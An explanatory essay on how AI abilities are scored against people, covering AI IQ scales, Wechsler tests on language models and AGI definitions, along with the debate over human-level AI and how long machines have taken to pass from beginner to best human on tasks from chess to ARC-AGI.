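Machines are now superhuman at some tasks, yet on others nobody has shown that they match a six-year-old. Several researchers have nevertheless tried to combine such results into a single score. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) reports the results of a 2014 test given to 50 search engines and to people aged 6, 12 and 18. The 6-year-olds scored 55.5 out of 100, the 12-year-olds 84.5 and the 18-year-olds 97. The best search engine, Google, scored 26.5.

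### How the weights put Google below a six-year-old

The test had 15 parts in four groups. Taking in words, sounds and images counted for 10% of the marks, and producing them counted for another 10%. Mastering knowledge, which meant general knowledge, translation and calculation, counted for 15%. What Liu and Shi call innovation, such as making associations, guessing, finding rules and writing a short story from a few keywords, counted for the other 65%. They set these weights using the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing what the others think.

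The search engines matched or beat the people on knowledge but scored almost nothing on innovation. A system with no marks for innovation could get at most 35, which is less than the six-year-old scored.

The table shows how much the result depends on the weights. The scores for each group are invented, but they produce the real totals for the six-year-old and Google.

| | Six-year-old | Search engine |
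|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | 100 | 65 |
| Mastering knowledge | 20 | 100 |
| Innovation | 50 | 0 |
| Producing information | 100 | 50 |
| **Total with the 2014 weights** | 55.5 | 26.5 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| **Total with the knowledge and innovation weights swapped** | 40.5 | 76.5 |

Swapping two weights reverses the ranking, although the child's and the search engine's answers have not changed. There are good reasons to value invention more than knowing the longest river in the world, but the ranking then depends on that judgement as much as on the test results.

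The human scores are also shaky. Liu and Shi describe "three human subjects", which suggests one person of each age, though later papers call them groups. They converted the totals into a kind of IQ on which 100 is the average of the 50 search engines and three humans tested, so 100 was roughly the IQ of an average search engine. The 18-year-old's IQ was only 104.85 because the formula leaves out the usual step of multiplying by 15.

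*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) reports early results from a second round in 2016. Google had risen to 47.28 and Apple's Siri scored 23.94, but the human scores were still those from 2014. Under the 2014 rules every total is a multiple of 0.25, so Google's 47.28 must come from different weights, different marking or an average of several runs. It may not be comparable with the child's 55.5.

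*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) presents a later version of the scale, which adds abilities such as telling friends from enemies and disguising one's intentions. It also moves two parts of the test from the innovation group, where they had carried 17 of the group's 65 points, to the knowledge group. The column for the new weights is blank. The paper also defines a "Value IQ", which divides a product's score for serving people by its price, so discounting a smart speaker would raise its Value IQ.

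### Why one number works for people

Ordinary intelligence tests also add up scores from very different tasks, using weights that somebody chose. This causes less trouble because human abilities are positively correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and researchers have since found the same pattern in a wide range of mental tests.

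Suppose a test has n equally weighted parts, and each part correlates with every other at r. Each part then correlates with the total at

√((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If ten parts correlate with one another at 0.4, each part correlates with the total at about 0.68, so the total is a fairly good guide to how someone did on each part. If the parts were unrelated, that figure would be only 0.32. Positive correlations also make the choice of weights less important, because people who score well under one set of weights usually score well under another.

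Machines show a similar pattern when researchers compare them with each other. *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), cites two 2024 studies that found AI systems' abilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computation used to train them. Larger language models tend to be better at most things, so a single score can rank them reasonably well.

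Even if abilities rise together across machines, a single score may be a poor way to compare machines with people. Three models could be at the 90th, 95th and 99th human percentiles for vocabulary and at the 1st, 3rd and 5th for rotating shapes, so that a model better at one is always better at the other. But a person at the 99th percentile for vocabulary would probably be above average at rotating shapes, while the best of these models is only at the 5th percentile. A chess program doesn't fit the pattern of abilities rising together at all, because it is superhuman at chess and can't do anything else.

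### Wechsler tests on language models

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the most widely used test of adult intelligence. It gives separate scores for verbal comprehension, working memory, perceptual reasoning and processing speed. Each score has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), researchers turned the test's questions into prompts, giving models the verbal and memory questions as text and giving the perceptual questions only to models that accept images. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for six multimodal models from around 2024. Clinical psychologists marked the answers. The last column is a simple average of the other three, added here to show the differences that a single score would hide.

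| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 113 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 112 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 112 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 101 |

By the average, Gemini 1.5 Flash looks like a typical adult, but it is far above average at memory tasks and below almost everyone at perceptual ones. Hardly any person has a profile like this. If verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.6 in people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

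15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 13 points

GPT-4o's difference is 83 points, or more than six standard deviations. If people's differences followed a bell curve, fewer than one person in a hundred million would have a difference that large in either direction.

The human norms cause several other problems. The memory tests stop at eight or nine items, because few people can manage more, so a score of 150 shows only that a model reached the top of the scale. At the bottom, all six models got the same very low score for spotting what is missing from a picture. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also left out the tasks that require hands, such as arranging blocks, and couldn't calculate a score for processing speed.

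A vocabulary score also means something different for a machine. Adults who grew up speaking the same language have had broadly similar chances to learn its words, so a large vocabulary is some evidence that a person learns quickly. It isn't evidence that a language model learns quickly, because the model has read far more than any person could.

To get round the limits of the human test, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote harder questions of similar kinds, including number sequences with up to 1,600 items. One set of puzzles about balanced scales came in a text version and a picture version. In an easy example, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the task is to find what balances one yellow triangle.

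Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% of these puzzles in words but only 69% in pictures. The researchers see such gaps as signs of a basic limit in the models' design, but their own results make this doubtful, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did less well at spotting missing parts of pictures, scoring 80%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored only 63%. The new questions can track such progress, and their scale isn't capped at human performance. However, the researchers set that scale using models and give no human scores, so the test can't show how models compare with people.

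*Species of Mind* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares models with people of different ages on a reasoning test designed for adolescents and young adults. Fifteen-year-olds averaged 46%, 18-year-olds 57% and university students 70%. GPT-5 scored 90% and a DeepSeek model 66%. Despite GPT-5's higher total, the students did better than the models on visual and spatial tasks.

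The same researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini some simpler puzzles that most eight-year-olds can do, in which every row and column of a grid must contain a square, a triangle, a circle and a cross. ChatGPT did very badly at first, and Gemini responded that the puzzles were unsolvable. Both solved all of them after the researchers presented the grids differently. An estimate of either model's "mental age" from these puzzles would therefore have depended mostly on the format.

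### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of research into how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% would count as AGI.

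| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

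A model can't make up for a weakness by being superhuman elsewhere, because no ability can add more than 10% to the total score. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, and a system that could prove the Riemann Hypothesis would get the same mark. This cap makes sense for judging whether a machine has reached the level of an educated adult, but it means the scale can't be used to measure how far a machine is beyond that level.

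The adult at the top of the scale is also unusually accomplished. One sample question asks for the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal to 1. The answer is 4, but many people with degrees in history or law couldn't work it out. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, rather than anyone with a college degree. They publish totals for the two models but none for people. An ordinary graduate might score 90%, or 75%, so GPT-5's 57% is not 57% of a typical adult's score.

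Both models get zero for storing memories because they keep nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues count the use of long context windows to make up for this among "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. They argue that this workaround is expensive and fails for work that builds up over weeks. A newer model's score could depend on whether the evaluator counts saved notes as memory.

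### What an average does with a zero

The choice of average matters too. Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

The geometric mean, which the AI GameStore researchers used for their games, is

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

Scores of 90 and zero are both misleading, because the first suggests a system that is nearly as good as an educated adult at everything and the second suggests one that can do nothing. If the weakest ability improves from 0 to 1 out of 100, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 63. The geometric mean would also give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score of zero, although GPT-5 is clearly better.

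Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a very similar case, a system with a total of 90% that can't store memories, and say that it would have a form of amnesia. Henry Molaison was in a similar position after brain surgery in 1953. He could no longer form most new lasting memories, and although his IQ remained above average, he needed care for the rest of his life. A single score is unreliable for a person whose abilities don't follow the usual human pattern, and machines' abilities normally don't follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

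### Percentiles and separate scales

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by percentile instead of a total score. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and the next level requires the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow systems separately, so a Go program can rank very highly at Go without being called generally intelligent.

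To be rated at a given level, a general system needs to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, but not all. A model at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 1st percentile on the rest could therefore count as an expert. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the other 40% are. Failing at crossword puzzles would matter little to most people, but a system that couldn't learn from its mistakes would be a poor replacement for an expert.

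*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, compares each ability separately with the scores of a representative sample of adults. A model could be at the 99th percentile for one ability and the 1st for another, and both results would stay visible.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took a similar approach in the AI capability indicators it published in June 2025. The indicators have nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and social interaction. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, the OECD included physical skills such as handling objects. Each scale has five levels, with the fifth representing human-level ability, and the OECD placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The levels describe what a system can do, so they are easier for a government official to interpret than a percentile. But moving from level 3 to level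 4 may not be equally hard on every scale, so averaging the nine levels would also weight them arbitrarily.

Separate scores still depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide which abilities to include and how to test them, but they let readers apply their own weights. A company choosing software to summarise contracts can ignore the score for vision, but a company building a household robot has to consider it.

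### The dispute over general human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". The four authors work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics.

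In an article from the University of California, where three of the researchers work, Johnson explains that they look for several levels of evidence instead of one decisive test. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The researchers believe that current models meet the first two standards, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few people meet either. They also consider many features of human thought unnecessary for intelligence.

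A zero for long-term memory is therefore unlikely to change their minds, since nobody would say that Molaison had stopped being intelligent. Evidence that the models' results don't carry over to new problems should matter more. If models that win olympiad medals regularly failed at practical problems they hadn't practised, the case for competent reasoning across many fields would be much weaker. So far, the October results from First Proof suggest that the models' results do carry over, at least in mathematics, because the problems came from unpublished research.

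The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik disagrees with them in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), where she makes her case through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the traditional tale of stone soup, strangers offer to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply all the real ingredients. Gopnik has used the tale before to argue that much of what looks like a model's intelligence comes from the people who wrote its training text and corrected its answers.

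In a related argument in 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik compared language models to writing and libraries, which pass on what people already know. Children also discover things for themselves by acting on the world and seeing what happens. On this view, even a high exam score is weak evidence of intelligence, because the knowledge behind it came from other people. Four-year-olds know far less than adults, but they learned the unusual blicket rule more readily.

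Some recent results count against Gopnik's position. GPT-5 did better than adults at finding the unusual rule when it could choose its own tests, and GPT-6 Astra completed unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline. Neither result is decisive, because both models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may have practised similar tasks. The challenge would be much stronger if a system with only about as much experience as a four-year-old explored a new environment and worked out its rules as well as a child does. If systems failed at this even with far more experience, that would support Gopnik's position.

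Another view is that asking for one common scale is a mistake. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects to some details of the argument but objects more to the question itself. It points out that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to AGI, as if the two were the same.

The evidence on uneven profiles supports a broader version of this view. A person's test scores are useful because they predict how that person will do on other tasks, but the prediction depends on a pattern of abilities that machines don't share. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the human brain and machine-learning models are organised in the same way. Two people could therefore agree about every score in this dispute and still disagree about whether a machine has "human-level intelligence", because they weight knowledge, learning and memory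 differently.

Better data could weaken the case against a common scale. Researchers could give people and models many varied tasks, calculate a total score from half of them, and check how well it predicts performance on the other half. If a model with the same total as a typical 12-year-old also did about as well on most of the remaining tasks, the comparison would be informative. The results from *LEVANTE-bench* are not encouraging, because questions that were hard for children were only slightly more likely to be hard for the models.

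## How long machines take to pass from beginner to best human

A machine that reaches the level of the weakest person should overtake the strongest soon afterwards if people differ only slightly compared with the whole span of possible ability, but it could take decades if they differ a great deal. According to the forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, this matters because the width of the human range affects how much time there would be between AI that changes the economy and AI that could threaten human survival.

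### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the range of human intelligence is narrow. People deal only with other people in everyday life, so they imagine a scale that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky draws a much longer line, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

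This argument about brain designs becomes a forecast only if the effort of improving a machine depends on the distance between designs. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates the forecast with a hypothetical AI that reaches a mouse's level in 2020, a chimpanzee's in 2030, an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. The forecast also assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines this assumption, and machines' uneven test scores make it doubtful.

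AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that similar brains can perform very differently, just as similar bodies can. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations also appear in every generation, so people's abilities would vary no matter how hard brains were to design. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, even if the machine was hard to build and would be hard to improve.

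If this is right, differences between people are weak evidence that machines will improve either quickly or slowly. How long machines have taken in the past is better evidence.

### Crossings that took decades

The table shows seven older cases. The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks* and the rest from AI Impacts.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the world champion | About 38 |
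| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, best human | More than 30 |
| Poker (Texas hold'em with fixed bets) | 1997, better than average | 2015, nearly perfect | 18 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, about level with specialists | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

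Most of these dates depend on judgement. For chess, AI Impacts takes the start date from a chart by Moravec, which lists a 1957 program at a rating of about 800 without a source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Ending the period with Deep Blue's 1997 win instead of Rybka's 2006 rating would shorten it to 40 years. Machines clearly took decades to go from beginner to best human at chess, but the total is uncertain by a decade or so.

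The evidence for the start date is weaker in draughts. Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television in 1956, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes a reported rise in IBM's share price as a weak sign that the program played at least as well as a beginner. The end date comes from the match that Tinsley had to abandon because of illness.

Early Go programs didn't play in human tournaments, so Grace relies on informed guesses about their strength. Their progress was very uneven. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone handicap, a huge head start, to beat an 11-year-old. As of September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to best human, but a forecaster who saw only those six months would think Yudkowsky was right.

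Korzekwa (2020) bases the starting level for StarCraft on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. His comparison also starts with the original StarCraft and ends with its sequel, StarCraft II. He labels the end point "superhuman" in his table but claims only a high professional level in the text, and even that is debatable because AlphaStar clicked in precise bursts.

The retinopathy case covers only the top of the range from beginner to best human. Retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye, which diabetes can cause and specialists look for in photographs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes they identify as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes they identify as healthy. Aysja Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, reports that 14 eye specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity.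 A 1996 program had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, and Google's 2016 program had 97.5% and 93.4%.

Johnson describes this as taking around ten years, but her dates are 20 years apart. The last small improvement to specialist level therefore took as long as the whole progression from beginner to best human in StarCraft. Other programs didn't necessarily reach the same level as Google's. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on photographs of 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders.

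ImageNet is the only fast crossing in the table, and its length depends heavily on whose score represents trained people. AI Impacts measures from the median of five untrained people to Karpathy's score, which gives three years. If the end point is instead the best of the five researchers who trained for two months, the crossing took about ten years, because machines didn't pass that score on the original pictures until 2022. Before that, machines had needed at least 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting from an early image network of 1998.

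### Why the human range might be wide

On the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander suggests that people vary so much at chess because brains didn't evolve to play it. He compares the brain to a powerful computer locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. A child could use it to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but the calculator would be extremely slow. A brain that is superb at vision may likewise play chess through a clumsy workaround, and some people's workarounds may be much better than others'.

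This theory predicts that people differ little in ability on tasks that evolution did prepare them for, so machines should cross the human range quickly on those tasks. ImageNet seems to fit if Karpathy's score marks the end point, but people did not evolve to name 120 breeds of dog. Alexander himself doubts the theory because of driving, which relies on seeing and moving. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars seemed to have stalled at a level between the worst and the best human drivers.

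### The crossings of the 2020s

The next table uses the mathematics and ARC results reported earlier. The ARC rows end at a score slightly above the average person's because nobody knows what the best person would score.

| Task | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, to Olympiad gold | October 2021, slightly below children aged 9–12 | July 2025, gold-medal level | 3 years 9 months |
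| Mathematics, to open problems | October 2021, as above | November 2026, Riemann Hypothesis (with a mathematician) | 5 years 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025, about 3% | December 2025, 54% | 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, 0.5% | September 2026, 62.7% | About 6 months |

The first mathematics row ends below the level of the best human, since about two dozen contestants outscored the machines at the 2025 Olympiad. The second ends closer to that level, but its final result was joint work. Both rows start with simple word problems and end with proofs, so they combine different tests.

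The ARC-AGI-2 date depends on which human average is used. The foundation's 60% would put the date somewhat later, but no later than July 2026. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* covers only the 120 puzzles used to score commercial models. About 4.8 of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved it, an average of at most 53%. That average may understate what people can do, because participants had a fixed time and earned a bonus per solution, which made it worthwhile to skip hard puzzles.

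A score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's private games is probably above the average person's, since OpenAI estimates that testers scored 48% on the easier public games.

Yudkowsky has since conceded on social media that he underestimated the distance between his village idiot and Einstein. He also pointed out that getting from one to the other had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that machines had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. Five years is far longer than the overnight jump in Alexander's example, but far shorter than the time machines took to go from beginner to best human in chess.

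### Ability carried over from other tasks

Each of the older game programs played only one game, so progress in chess did little for Go. A language model is trained on a large share of human writing, including arithmetic, programming and logic, so it may start partway up the human range on a new test. An improvement in its general reasoning can also raise its scores on many tests at once.

Chess can test whether general models improve faster than dedicated programs, because both have played it. Dedicated programs gained about 2,100 Elo points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year. On ChessBenchLLM, the best rating for a general language model rose from 1643 for a 2023 model to 2243 in November 2026, or roughly 200 points a year. The comparison is crude because the rating scales differ and GPT-4 played very badly in between, but it suggests that general models are improving faster than the dedicated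 programs did, probably with help from what people have written about chess. General models are still below master level, so ability carried over from other tasks doesn't guarantee a quick rise from beginner to best human.

Practice on similar tests may also have helped. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grid format as ARC-AGI-1, on which machines took about six years to go from 20% to 97.5%. The seven months in the table came at the end of that longer effort.

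### Computing power and spending

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs' ratings with the computing power they used. It attributes only 12% of the variation in ratings to everything else, including better algorithms. This may overstate the role of hardware, because computers and algorithms improved over the same decades and a statistical comparison can't easily separate their effects.

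On the rough assumption that the computing power available to chess programs doubled every two years, their 49-year rise from beginner to best human took about 24 doublings. They gained an average of about 86 Elo points per doubling. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold each year, because companies were spending more as well as buying better chips. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, so at that rate 24 doublings would take 12 years instead of 49.

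Faster growth in computing power could therefore explain a large part of the speed-up, perhaps a factor of four. It can't easily explain the shortest crossings, because at the same rate computing power would only double in the six months it took the best ARC-AGI-3 score to rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. Other changes must have mattered, such as better training methods or practice on similar games.

### Tests that were about to fall

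The apparent speed-up may also come partly from the choice of tests, since people compare themselves with machines mainly where both have a chance of winning. A commenter on Alexander's article points out that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or at political charm.

Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* describes how researchers build new benchmarks from the failures of current models. Those models score low on such a test at first, even if they lack only one or two skills. Once developers add the missing skills, scores can rise very quickly.

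Reports can introduce further selection when they choose which benchmarks to include. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, a researcher says that the AI Index team analysed some 50 benchmarks and included just over 20, leaving out some that had shown minimal progress. Many of those were probably flat because scores were already near the maximum, but omitting them still makes progress on a typical benchmark look faster.

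The table above has a similar bias, because it leaves out crossings that haven't finished. Household robots still perform well below the level of an ordinary adult, and the latest multimodal models tested on children's mental rotation tasks scored at about chance. Including such cases would make progress in the 2020s look much less uniformly fast.

The choice of tests is a poor explanation for the faster progress in mathematics, though. The Olympiad dates from 1959 and the Riemann Hypothesis from 1859, and nobody chose either because machines were about to succeed at it. Mathematics is therefore the best evidence that machines really are passing from beginner to best human faster on some tasks. The ARC results are weaker evidence because both sets of puzzles were new and aimed at the weaknesses of current models.

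### One line for all of humanity

A popular type of chart shows benchmark scores rising steeply through a horizontal line marked "human performance". Our World in Data publishes a version based on Contextual AI's figures. Some charts put the human line at 100%, while Contextual AI puts it at zero and the best score in the benchmark's original paper at −1:

scaled score = (machine − human) / |starting score − human|

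The result depends on which person represents human level. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. Suppose the first model scores 10% and a later one scores 50%. Measured against the student, the later model is at (50 − 40) / 30 = +0.33, which is above human level, but measured against the medallist it is at (50 − 90) / 80 = −0.5, only halfway from the first model's score to human level. Neither chart would show the 50-point gap between the two people, and the durations in this section are meant to measure how long machines take to cross that gap.

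The lines can also look steep when progress is steady. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* models a benchmark score as an S-curve, because scores can't go below zero or above 100%. In a common version of that curve, the score rises from 10% to 90% when ability increases by 4.4 / a, where a is the steepness of the benchmark. If ability grows by one unit a year, this takes 4.4 years when a is 1 and 1.1 years when a is 4. A test whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve, so machines can quickly go from failing nearly all of it to solving nearly all of it, even if their ability grows at a constant rate.

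The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places several groups of people on the same ability scale as AI models, instead of using a single human baseline. The scale is based mainly on technical and scientific benchmarks.

| Group | Position on the scale | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
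| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Specialists in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On this scale, top performers are as far above specialists as specialists are above average people, so a chart with a single line at the specialists' level would leave out the upper half of the range. Machines would take nearly five years to go from the level of average people to that of top performers, about the same as in mathematics.

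The positions are uncertain because most groups have only two to four scores, and the top performers' position depends on the MATH medallist and one top player on another test. The lab also removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, average people ranked above the specialists. The October 2027 projection already looks too late for mathematics.

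### Tasks that machines have not yet crossed

These durations are most useful for tasks that general models already do about as well as a beginner and that a program can grade. For such tasks, the example of mathematics suggests allowing a few years to go from beginner to best human, rather than the decades chess took or the single day in Alexander's example. Even then, matching an average person is weak evidence that a machine will soon overtake the best. The retinopathy programs started close to specialists and still needed 20 years.

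We can't predict from these durations when a machine will first reach beginner level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that reaching it took almost no time in chess, up to 19 years in Go and more than 47 years in summarising texts. A household robot that can't yet clear a table reliably could take a short or a long time to get there. Tasks such as choosing a research direction also lack the quick feedback that helped in games and mathematics. AI Impacts adds that past durations would become less informative if AI began to speed up its own improvement.

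There is also little reason to expect progress to pause at the level of the best human. The top chess program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year, compared with 43 a year while it was within the human range.
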